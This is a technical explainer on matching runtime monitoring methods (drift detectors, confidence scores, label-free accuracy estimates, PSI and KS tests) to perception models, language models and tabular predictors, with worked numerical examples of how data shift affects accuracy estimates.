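# Matching runtime monitoring methods to AI components: perception models, language models and tabular predictors

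## What runtime monitors watch, and the three kinds of component

A runtime monitor observes an AI model in use and raises a warning when the model's inputs have changed or its outputs may be wrong. AI models also need ordinary software monitoring, which counts crashes, error codes and slow responses, but a model can go wrong without changing any of those counts. For example, an outdated credit model still returns a number between 0 and 1. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while their predictions get worse.

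AI systems need monitoring after release even if they were tested beforehand. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, observe that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the conditions of real use. They sort monitoring after release into six categories, including security and legal compliance. The methods described here fall under what they call functionality monitoring, which addresses the question "Does the system continue to work as intended?"

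A monitor of this sort attaches to a component, which is one trained model inside a larger system, with its own inputs, outputs and versions. A component can make an error without the system failing. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes an object detector that finds cars in camera images and passes them to a tracker, separate software that records where each car was. The tracker loses a car only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a single miss is a component error that the system absorbs. In the paper's scenario, with a stopped car ahead, five further misses, making fourteen in a row, lead to a crash.

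Identifying an error requires a label, the true answer or outcome to check the output against. For a loan, the label is whether the borrower repaid. Developers have labels for their training data, but once a system is in use, labels come late, cost money or never come, which Rao and colleagues list among the barriers to monitoring. Most monitoring methods exist because, without immediate and free labels, a monitor can't simply count mistakes.

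### Three families of method

A drift detector tests whether recent data or errors differ from a reference, the data that the monitor treats as normal. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping site with a model that predicts which customers are about to leave. Page visits from younger users suddenly drop, and the detector on that data column raises an alert. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, which requires no action. A competitor's flash sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a silent change of data format may have corrupted the column, and someone must repair the pipeline. The alert shows only that the data differ from the reference, so an engineer has to find the cause.

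A confidence measure is a score for one output that should either estimate its chance of being correct or rank it against other outputs by that chance. The simplest one, available from most image classifiers, is the highest class probability. The network computes a probability for every class and returns the class with the highest. An operator then sets a threshold for human review. If the threshold is 0.80 and the classifier returns "cat" at 0.62, a person checks the image.

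A performance proxy estimates accuracy or quality over a batch of many outputs without labels for most of them. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) starts with cases where a model is known to have been right or wrong, and uses them to train a second model to predict whether the first will get a new case right. It then applies the second model to an unlabeled dataset. If the predicted chance of a correct answer averages 0.83 over 10,000 product reviews, the estimated accuracy is 83%, though the quality of this estimate depends on how well the second model predicts.

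The same number can belong to more than one family. The classifier's highest probability is a confidence measure when an operator uses it to decide whether to hold back a single picture. Its average over a month is a performance proxy, and comparing this month's scores with last year's is drift detection. Each use involves a different claim, which needs its own evidence.

### One output, or the component as a whole

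Monitors are used to answer two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a particular output should be used, which has to be decided before anybody acts on it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, has a monitor accept or reject each image individually. It then measures how many dangerous images the monitor filters out, how many it lets through and how many safe ones it wrongly rejects. The second question is whether the component has got worse, which is judged over many cases, and an answer next week may be soon enough.

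A monitoring method can be excellent at estimating a model's overall accuracy and still be useless for finding individual mistakes. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of daytime images and 70% of night images, and its monitor gives every daytime image a score of 0.9 and every night image 0.7. As long as those two rates hold, the average score equals the accuracy for any mix of day and night images. With an even mix, for example, both are 0.8. But the scores can't help find the 300 mistakes among 1,000 night images, because all of those images have the same score.

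The reverse happens too. Let the monitor give each correct output 0.99 and each wrong one 0.95. A threshold of 0.97 then catches every error. But if accuracy collapses from 90% to 50%, the average score slips only from 0.986 to 0.970, and anyone who reads that average as an accuracy estimate will believe that all is well. (Counting the scores below 0.97 would reveal the collapse, but it takes labels to find that cut in the first place.)

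Researchers call these two properties calibration and discrimination. Scores are calibrated when the stated probability matches the observed frequency, so that 80% of outputs scored 0.8 are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn correct output has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring averages 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of a constant score equal to overall accuracy, which has zero calibration error but no discrimination.

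Training techniques popular for improving calibration can make confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*. For one network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 90.8%. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, lowered it to 81.9%. Another technique, focal loss, left it almost unchanged at 90.7%, so the damage depends on the method. None of the techniques they tried on that network raised the AUROC.

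For language models, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) shows how many correct answers are lost when a confidence score only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones. It simulates a model that answers 25% of questions wrongly and has a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71, roughly the average in the studies it reviews. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding low-scoring answers, the operator must also withhold 52% of the correct ones. Even when a score discriminates well, some wrong answers still receive high confidence. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), one system made 6 errors among 819 answers with a confidence of 0.97 or more. That error rate of 0.7% is consistent with the scores, but this does not help anyone who acted on one of the six wrong answers.

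Drift detectors address the second question. Leest and colleagues explain that these detectors judge batches of inputs. A rise in the average age of loan applicants, for example, gives a bank no reason to doubt its score for a particular applicant. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection checks single inputs and flags those far from the training data. It may flag one very unusual application in a month when the applicants as a group have not changed.

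### Three ways in which the data can shift

Write X for a component's input and Y for the label. P(X,Y) is then the joint distribution, which states how often each combination of input and label occurs. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, start from the fact that it splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y)

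P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y) is the mix of labels. P(Y|X) is the chance of each label given an input, and P(X|Y) is the mix of inputs with a given label. The kinds of shift differ in which of these distributions change.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a camera's images become darker when the light fades, but there are as many cars on the road as before and the correct label for any given image does not change.

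In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. González and colleagues give the example of a model trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 9 and then used only on binary numbers. The digits 2 to 9 no longer appear, but the 0s and 1s look like those in the training data.

Concept shift is a change in the relationship between input and label, so P(Y|X) changes. In the scheme used by *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021), P(X|Y) changes too. The paper gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common example in lending. After such a change, an applicant may be more likely to default than one with the same income and debts was a year earlier.

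The types of shift overlap, because label shift also changes P(Y|X). In a hypothetical group of 1,000 borrowers, 50 default. Before applying, 40% of the defaulters and 10% of the others had missed a payment. That makes 20 defaulters and 95 others with a missed payment on file, so the chance of default given a missed payment is 20 in 115, or 17%. If 100 of the 1,000 default and the missed-payment rates in both groups stay the same, the figures become 40 and 90, and the chance rises to 31%. A model that still returns 17% then badly underestimates the risk. This is why González and colleagues say that a classifier's probabilities need recalibration after label shift.

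A single event can be both label shift and covariate shift. If each input can belong to only one class, a change in class frequencies alters P(X) but not P(Y|X), so it meets both definitions. González and colleagues avoid this overlap by counting a change as covariate shift only if P(X|Y) changes too.

Inputs alone are not enough to distinguish the kinds of shift with certainty, and concept shift may leave the inputs looking unchanged. Leest and colleagues therefore treat changes in inputs or predictions as possibly benign, and concept shift as usually harmful and hard to detect.

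"Drift" and "shift" are mostly interchangeable, and label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift". Confusingly, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, use "label drift" for a change in the model's predictions, which can change while the true labels do not. In the later review, Naveed and colleagues use the clearer term "prediction drift" and warn that such drift does not by itself establish a loss of accuracy.

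### What each kind of component gives a monitor to read

A tabular predictor takes a row of named features and returns a class or a number, often a single probability. It is the easiest of the three kinds to monitor. Each column has a meaning and a plausible range, so a monitor can track it separately and a person can understand an alert such as "the income field is empty in 12% of this week's rows." Each row also produces exactly one output to score.

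A perception model turns sensor data into classes, boxes or maps. One colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels consists of about 6.2 million numbers, none of which means anything on its own. An object detector outputs a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. The number of boxes varies from image to image and depends partly on the confidence threshold the operator sets, since a lower threshold lets more boxes through. The usual measure of whether a box is correct is intersection over union, the area that the predicted box shares with the true box divided by the area that the two cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 20, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, which gives 0.67. Whether that counts as correct depends on a cut-off that someone has to choose beforehand.

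Detectors attach confidence scores to boxes. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring laser-based detectors, points out that an object the detector misses may have no candidate box to score. Monitors can catch some of these misses in video. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a monitor that checks for flicker, because a real object should not keep appearing and disappearing in successive frames. However, an object missed in every frame produces no flicker. A monitor with access to the network can also read activations, the numbers that the network's inner layers compute on the way to an output.

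A language model takes text and returns text of any length, and it may answer the same question differently the next time. "You have 30 days to return it" and "Returns are accepted for a month after delivery" may both be right, so comparing the output with a stored answer is a poor test. Naveed and colleagues note that judging such open-ended output may require a person or a method that can compare meanings. The model produces its text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. Only some vendors share these probabilities. Without them, a monitor has only the text, including any statement of confidence the model writes when asked for one.

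### Three example components

Three invented components will serve as examples throughout.

The first is a loan-default predictor. A lender feeds it 40 named features for each applicant, such as income, existing debt and missed payments, and it returns one probability that the applicant will default within twelve months. The lender built the model, keeps every version and makes about 2,000 loans a month with it. A loan made in March gets its label the following March, and rejected applicants never get one.

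The second component is a camera-based object detector that a delivery company runs in its vans. It draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and cars ten times a second. Its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the company specified it, is town streets in daylight. The company holds the model and can read any layer. Labels don't arrive automatically, so staff draw the true boxes by hand on a few hundred images a month. The company releases a new version of the detector with each quarterly software update.

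The third is a language model that answers an online shop's customers about deliveries, returns and refunds. The shop rents the model from a vendor. For each question, the shop sends the question and its own instructions through the vendor's interface and gets back only text, without token probabilities or access to the model's layers. Employees read a small sample of the conversations and mark the answers right or wrong. The vendor can replace the model on its own schedule, and participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases.

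## What makes a monitoring method applicable to a component

A monitoring method suits a particular component and purpose, and may no longer be suitable if either changes. For example, a drift detector can show a lender that its applicants have changed, but not whether an individual score is wrong.

Publications often leave readers to match monitoring methods to components. In the 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues, 64% of the academic studies and 72% of the sources outside academic publishing name no application domain, because their methods are meant to work in any domain. Even a single component can leave several methods to choose from. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) compares six procedures for monitoring a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. The procedures combine three definitions of good performance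 with two sources of data. The choice of definition affects how easily people can interpret the result, what they must assume and how soon they detect a problem.

A sensible start is to write a component profile, which describes the component's inputs, outputs, accessible internals, label supply and update history. For the online shop's language model, the profile already excludes several methods:

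| Part of the profile | Entry for the shop's language model | What the entry rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Questions in free text, plus the shop's instructions | Separate checks on named columns |
| Outputs | Free text of any length | Marking by exact match with a stored answer |
| Accessible internals | None | Scores based on token probabilities or activations |
| Label supply | A small sample that employees read | Quick error counts for rare kinds of question |
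| Update history | The vendor replaces the model on its own schedule | A reference that stays valid indefinitely |

### Five conditions

The five conditions below are a synthesis of the requirements stated in papers on particular methods. A method is applicable to a component only if it meets all five for the intended purpose.

1. The monitor can read the signal. One accuracy estimator, from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, needs a confidence score for every output. The lender meets this condition because its predictor returns a probability. The shop doesn't, because its vendor returns only text.

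2. The signal tracks the errors that matter. Suppose the loan predictor treats an empty income field as an income of zero and so overstates the applicant's risk. The share of empty fields then tracks a real error. For a failing case, Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, cites a study of deployed supply-chain models. Every drift test in that study gave a highly significant result, and none of the results mattered to operations.

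3. The reference belongs to the running version. The lender keeps every version, so it can run the current one on last year's applications and use those scores as its reference. The delivery company fails this condition if it installs a new detector and compares its activations with ones stored from the old detector. Those numbers can differ even for identical images.

4. Enough data arrives in time to act. Say the delivery company labels 400 randomly chosen images a month and the detector handles 90% of them correctly. The standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so a fall to 80% would be obvious well before the next quarterly release. The lender can't rely on labels in this way, because it waits a year for them. Solozobov puts the usual delay at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. Doing without labels brings a different problem: according to *Prediction-Powered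 Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), label-free monitors typically need many samples.

5. Someone has tested the link on this component's own errors. The lender can take old loans with known outcomes and check whether the predictor misjudged the ones that the monitor would have flagged more often than the rest. The shop fails this condition if it adopts a confidence measure only because the measure worked on somebody else's model. Even a test on the right component can go out of date, since, as Garg and colleagues point out, neural networks calibrated on one kind of data are seldom calibrated on another.

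The second and fifth conditions are separate because a signal may track errors even when no one has evidence that it does, and getting that evidence requires labels.

### Why unlabeled data alone cannot reveal accuracy

A label-free monitor can't measure accuracy unless someone adds an assumption about how the data have changed. The argument has four premises:

1. The monitor works from the new inputs, the component's outputs and internal values, and whatever its operator stored earlier, such as labeled training data.
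2. The component computes its outputs and internal values from the inputs, without access to the true labels.
3. P(Y|X) can change while the mix of inputs stays the same.
4. Accuracy depends on P(Y|X), because it is the share of cases in which the label matches the output.

It follows that two worlds can give the monitor exactly the same material while the component's accuracy differs between them.

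Suppose the shopping site's model predicts that 200 of 1,000 customers will leave and 800 will stay. In world A, 160 of the 200 leave and 740 of the 800 stay, so the model is right about 900 customers, or 90%. In world B, the customers have browsed exactly as in world A, but a competitor has halved its prices, which none of the model's features record. As a result, 180 of the 200 leave and only 420 of the 800 stay, so the model is right about 600 customers, or 60%.

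Until the customers leave, the monitor has the same 1,000 rows and the same 1,000 predictions in both worlds, so every average, drift test and confidence score is the same too. An estimate of 90% would be correct in world A but 30 points too high in world B. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 75%, which is 15 points off in both.

Collecting more rows does not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited unlabeled inputs reveal only the distribution of the inputs. A second model that checks the predictions using the same rows does not help either. Knowing the competitor's prices would help, but they are not in the component's data.

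Garg and colleagues state that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data is identifiable if and only if the labeled old data, the unlabeled new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine P(Y|X) uniquely. Identifiable means that the available data allow only one value for the accuracy. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the new data.

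Solozobov checked the blind spot on 1.37 million loans from the platform Lending Club, covering 11 years. When he altered only the labels, none of his label-free measures changed in any period. This result was inevitable, as he acknowledges by calling it a structural verification. When he altered the inputs instead, the population stability index, a common measure of how far a distribution has moved, rose by up to 1.84 for the features. An industry rule of thumb treats 0.2 as drift.

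Changes in P(Y|X) are common, at least for tabular predictors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* and found that these changes were the most common kind. One reason, according to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), is that tables often lack relevant variables, as with the competitor's prices.

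Label-free monitors can still detect changed inputs, and they can estimate accuracy when a suitable assumption holds. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) gives its statistical guarantees only "under certain assumptions".

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Assumptions about how the data has shifted help by narrowing the set of possible distributions. The two most common are covariate shift, which assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same, and label shift, which assumes that P(X|Y) stays the same. They can lead to different accuracy estimates for the same data.

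In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts pneumonia whenever a chest X-ray shows a shadow. Among 10,000 past patients with known diagnoses, 400 were ill, and 320 of those (80%) had a shadow. Of the 9,600 healthy patients, 480 (5%) had one. The model was right about 320 ill and 9,120 healthy patients, so its accuracy was 94.4%. Among 10,000 new patients without diagnoses, 2,000 have a shadow, compared with 800 of the past patients.

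Under covariate shift, patients with a shadow are as likely to be ill as before, and so are patients without one. Of the 800 past patients with a shadow, 40% were ill, so the model should be correct for 800 of the 2,000 new ones. Of the past patients without a shadow, 99.1% were healthy, which gives about 7,930 correct predictions out of 8,000. The estimated accuracy is therefore 87.3%. For richer inputs, the general method weights each old case by p_new(x)/p_old(x), the ratio of how common its input is now to how common it was. This fails for inputs that never occurred in the old data, because there are no old cases to weight.

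Under label shift, 80% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones still have a shadow. If π is the share who are ill, then

0.80π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.20

and π is 20%. The model is right about 1,600 of the 2,000 ill patients and 7,600 of the 8,000 healthy ones, so the estimated accuracy is 92%.

| | Past patients | New patients, assuming covariate shift | New patients, assuming label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
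| With a shadow | 800 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Ill | 400 | about 870 | 2,000 |
| Accuracy | 94.4% | 87.3% | 92.0% |

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends the label-shift calculation to any number of classes. It uses the confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each answer for each true class. The method needs only the model's predicted classes, which can be inaccurate. However, every class must have occurred in the old data, and the matrix must be invertible. With two classes, this means the model must predict "ill" at different rates for ill and healthy patients, because π would drop out of the equation if the rates were equal.

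The hospital can't use the count of shadows to choose between 87.3% and 92%. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that a method that is right under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

### Sparse joint shift

Both assumptions fail when labels and inputs change together in a way that neither describes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, introduce a weaker assumption for this case, called sparse joint shift. The label and a few features may change together, but the other features must keep their old distribution once the label and the changed features are known. Formally, let I be a set of at most m of the d features. The shift is m-sparse if

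p_old(other features | features in I, Y) = p_new(other features | features in I, Y)

One example is a model that predicts which customers will leave. After two years, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but within each state, the leavers' other features are distributed as before. The definition reduces to label shift when m = 0, and it also includes covariate shift when only a few features drive the change.

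The assumption makes accuracy identifiable because the shift within each state is ordinary label shift. The other features show how many customers are leaving there, just as shadows showed how many patients were ill. Since we don't know in advance that state is the feature that changed, the data must also be enough to distinguish this explanation from every other. Chen and colleagues prove that unlabeled inputs then determine the full joint distribution of features and labels if the remaining features are informative enough. With two classes, the remaining features must be distributed differently in each class. The theorem can't apply if m exceeds half of d, because two competing sets of changed features could then cover all the features and leave none to compare.

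SEES reweights the labeled old cases to resemble the unlabeled new ones, using weights that depend only on the label and at most m features. It then computes the model's accuracy on the reweighted cases and reports the features it used, which gives an engineer a possible explanation of the change. It has versions for discrete and continuous features.

Chen and colleagues tested SEES on records of COVID-19 tests. In the old data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In the new data, they raised this to 50% for the younger group and 80% for the older. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated a change of 16.7 points, the label-shift method of Lipton and colleagues 26.3, and a covariate-shift method 1.58. But they built this shift to satisfy their own assumption, so the result mainly shows that SEES works when the assumption is true.

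Their tests on real shifts are better evidence. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each estimate, in percentage points, for data that differed by US state or year.

| Dataset | SEES, continuous | SEES, discrete | Label-shift method | Covariate-shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

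SEES mostly does better, though its discrete version is slightly worse than the label-shift method on the insurance data. It is also slightly worse under pure label shift, which Chen and colleagues describe as a tradeoff for covering more kinds of change.

The sparse joint shift assumption suits tabular predictors best. The lender's 40 features have names, so someone can assess the claim that only region and the default rate changed. There are 40 ways to choose one changed feature, 780 ways to choose two and 9,880 ways to choose three, so an exhaustive search soon requires a lot of computation. The assumption makes little sense for the pixels in the van's camera images, because fading light changes nearly all of them.

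### How far unlabeled data can test the assumptions

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes that nobody can verify an assumption of covariate or label shift without labels from the new data. Unlabeled data can sometimes refute such an assumption, though some are easier to refute than others.

Unlabeled data can almost never refute covariate shift. Covariate shift allows any new mix of inputs, so unlabeled data can at most show that some inputs have no counterpart in the old data. It cannot show whether P(Y|X) is unchanged, which is the part that matters.

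Label shift rules out more. In the hospital example, it allows any share of shadows between 5% and 80%, so a share of 90% would refute it. A share of 20% falls within that range and can't refute it, but a second feature might. Suppose 70% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones used to have a fever. If 2,000 of the 10,000 new patients are ill, about 2,200 should have a fever. If the hospital counts 3,500, the label shift assumption is wrong. Lipton and colleagues describe a general version of this check, which weights the old cases by the estimated change in class frequencies and then compares their inputs with the new ones. A gap too large to be sampling error counts against label shift, but the absence of a gap doesn't prove label shift, since covariate shift could have produced the same inputs.

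The same reasoning applies to sparse joint shift. If no choice of m features makes the weighted old cases match the new ones, the assumption is false for that m. But a good match doesn't rule out other changes that the features don't record.

Some methods estimate only an upper bound on the error, but they too need an assumption about the missing labels. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes a method by Rosenfeld and Garg that trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the component on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The bound assumes that, from old data to new, the component's disagreement with the true labels rises no more than its disagreement with the critic. For the shopping site, the method would give the same bound in both worlds, so a bound valid in both would have to be at least 40%.

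Knowing how the data arise can give a reason to prefer one assumption over another. Lipton and colleagues associate label shift with predicting causes from effects, such as a disease from its symptoms, and covariate shift with predicting effects from causes. They add that neither assumption holds if an unobserved variable influences both input and label. In lending, a recession can do this by lowering the incomes on application forms and also making default more likely among people whose forms look the same.

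A few labels can distinguish world A from world B, which no amount of unlabeled data can do. If the shopping site learned the outcomes for 50 randomly chosen customers, it would expect 45 correct predictions in world A and 30 in world B, give or take two to four. Finer distinctions require many more labels. For classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, Han and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed per class grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes about four times as many. Rare classes also increase the amount of labeling. If 2% of the objects in the van's images are cyclists, finding 50 cyclists requires labeling about 2,500 objects.

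### Assumptions that hold only roughly

The impossibility argument is open to a fair objection because it allows P(Y|X) to change without limit. No assumption about real data holds exactly, and a monitor's estimate may be useful even if it is a few points off. If the model's chance of being right has changed by at most Γ on every input, a covariate-shift estimate of accuracy is off by at most Γ, apart from sampling error. The hospital's estimate of 87.3% would support the claim that accuracy is above 80% as long as Γ is below 7.3 points.

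*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) proposes this kind of check for language models that stand in for consumers in surveys. The check computes the worst case for each value of Γ and finds the value at which the conclusion would reverse. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) does something similar for treatment effects. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range of possible answers.

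Even a small violation of the label-shift assumption can cause a large error. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) discusses a relaxed label shift, in which the inputs typical of each class may change by up to a tolerance ε, for example because hospitals use different equipment. Suppose a new X-ray machine produces shadows in 10% of healthy patients instead of 5%. If 2,000 of 10,000 patients have shadows, the true share of ill patients is 14%, but the label-shift calculation still gives 20%, an error of about six points. The error can be much larger with a weaker sign of illness. Suppose a sign used to occur in 30% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and 25% of the new patients have it. The calculation gives 50% ill, but if the rate among healthy patients has also risen by five points, to 25%, the true figure is zero. The same five-point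 change now causes a fifty-point error because this sign does little to distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

The larger difficulty is that unlabeled data don't reveal Γ or ε, though there is some evidence that the visible change can serve as a guide. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analyzed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social-science experiments. Correcting for participants' recorded characteristics did not fully account for the differences between sites. But on their proposed standardized measures, the hidden change was often smaller than the visible one, so the visible change could serve as a bound on the hidden one.

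They limit this finding to settings like theirs, where experimenters try to keep everything the same and many small accidents cause the differences. They would not expect it to hold if one site recruited students and another only middle-aged people. The shopping example, where a competitor halves its prices, is also a poor fit. The visible change there is zero, so a bound based on it would also be zero, although accuracy has fallen by 30 points.

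## Detecting changes in inputs and outputs without labels

Without labels, a drift detector can compare a component's inputs or outputs with reference data. For a loan model, the inputs could be the incomes on applications, and the outputs could be the predicted chances of default. The detector raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit. Two batches of data always differ a little by chance, so a sensible limit depends on how many cases each batch contains.

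### Tests for one column of a table

Lenders mostly use the population stability index (PSI), according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. An analyst sorts the values of one column into B bins, often ten bins that each hold a tenth of the reference data. If q_j is the share of reference cases in bin j and p_j is the share of new cases, then

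PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) × ln(p_j / q_j)

A bin adds nothing if its share has stayed the same and a positive amount if it has changed. Swapping the old and new data doesn't affect the result.

Suppose 70% of the lender's applicants last year had no missed payments, 20% had one and 10% had more. This month, the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%. The three bins contribute 0.0154, 0.0112 and 0.0203, so the PSI is 0.047. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual rule of thumb to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. Under this rule, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a PSI between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher PSI may call for a new model. Other versions set the alarm threshold at 0.2, including the one in *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI.

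PSI works on categories, whose order doesn't matter, and on numbers once they are grouped into bins. If a bin has no new cases, the logarithm makes PSI infinite. Potgieter and colleagues leave such bins out of the sum.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins, but the values must have an order. Let F(x) be the share of cases with a value of x or less. The test finds the largest gap between the old and new shares:

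D = max |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

In the lender's example, the largest gap is at zero missed payments, where the share fell from 70% to 60%, so D is 0.10. With a very large reference and no drift, D exceeds about 1.36/√n in 5% of batches of n new cases. For 2,000 loans this threshold is about 0.03, so the KS test raises an alarm even though the PSI of 0.047 is too low to require action.

The KS test doesn't suit categories without an order. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of whether a customer applied at a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call. For such columns, Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the guide to an open-source monitoring library, lists the chi-squared test, which compares the count in each category with the count expected from the reference data.

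### Why PSI raises false alarms in small batches

PSI is above zero even when nothing has changed, because of chance differences between samples. If the bins aren't too sparse, it behaves approximately like this:

PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × χ²(B − 1)

Here n is the number of new cases, m is the number of reference cases, and χ²(B − 1) is a random draw from the chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of B − 1. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses this two-sample version to check that online experiments assign users to groups at random.

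With ten bins, 50 new cases and a very large reference, the average PSI without drift is 9/50, or 0.18, just below the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. If the reference also had only 50 cases, the average would be 0.36. The table applies the formula to other batch sizes, again with ten bins and a very large reference.

| New cases | Average PSI without drift | PSI exceeded by 5% of batches | Chance of PSI above 0.2 |
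|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 1.8% |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.085 | below 0.01% |
| 2,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0085 | practically zero |

The approximation underestimates how often PSI exceeds 0.25 in small batches. It predicts about 19% of batches of 50, but the share was 23.6% when Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million such batches. They also simulated a population whose true PSI was 0.1. PSI exceeded 0.25 in 54.6% of batches of 50 but only 0.03% of batches of 500, so the same change would often trigger an alarm at a small branch and almost never at a large one.

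*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on Adult Income, a standard tabular dataset with 14 features and about 30,000 people. To test for false alarms, it drew every daily batch from the reference data. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, PSI raised alarms on 30.0 of the 30 days at a batch size of 50, 29.0 at 100, 12.2 at 150 and 1.6 at 200.

The number of columns can explain the result at 50 cases. If each of the 14 columns has a 35% chance of a false alarm, at least one alarm a day is almost certain. But at 100 cases, a 1.8% chance per column would produce an alarm on only about 7 of the 30 days. Rare categories or the treatment of empty bins may explain the remaining alarms, because the formula assumes that no bin is nearly empty.

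Du Pisanie and colleagues set a better limit by simulation. They draw many batches of the same size as the monitored batch from the reference shares, calculate PSI for each and use the value that only 5% exceed. For the lender's 2,000 monthly loans and three bins, that value is about 0.003. The PSI of 0.047 is over fifteen times as large, so chance does not plausibly explain the increase in missed payments.

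### Why large batches make trivial changes significant

For a large lender, a limit that only rules out chance can flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a table in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5% among 100,000 customers. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so chance alone would produce a gap this large only 15 times in 10,000. The change is almost certainly real, but few lenders would care about it.

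They suggest measuring the size of the change instead. Their measure divides each category's change by √(q_j(1 − q_j)) and averages the results, giving more weight to larger categories. The formula doesn't use the number of customers. The change in the share of men scores 0.01, far below their proposed limit of 0.1, and the lender's change in missed payments scores 0.19, above the limit. PSI and this measure lead to opposite conclusions about the same applicants. Neither limit is based on evidence about the predictor's errors.

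Potgieter and colleagues let the bank choose a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable change in any category's share. Their test raises its strongest alarm only if the data would be unlikely for a population within that tolerance. However, they recommend tying δ to the sampling error, so it shrinks as the batch grows. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal categories, their settings make δ only 0.15 percentage points, so some trivial changes can again trigger alarms.

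A lender could instead derive δ from the losses it can accept. Potgieter and colleagues show that if no category's share moves by more than δ, the expected default rate moves by at most δ times the sum of the categories' default rates. If the three groups of applicants default at rates of 3%, 6% and 11%, a tolerance of five percentage points limits the change in the expected default rate to one percentage point. This limit holds only if the default rate within each group stays the same, which is the covariate shift assumption.

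### Tests for many columns together

Tests of single columns can miss a change in how columns relate to each other. Suppose half of all applicants have high incomes and half have high debts, and the two are unrelated, so a quarter fall into each combination. Later, everyone with a high income also has high debts, and the rest have neither. Each column still has a 50/50 split, so PSI and D are both zero.

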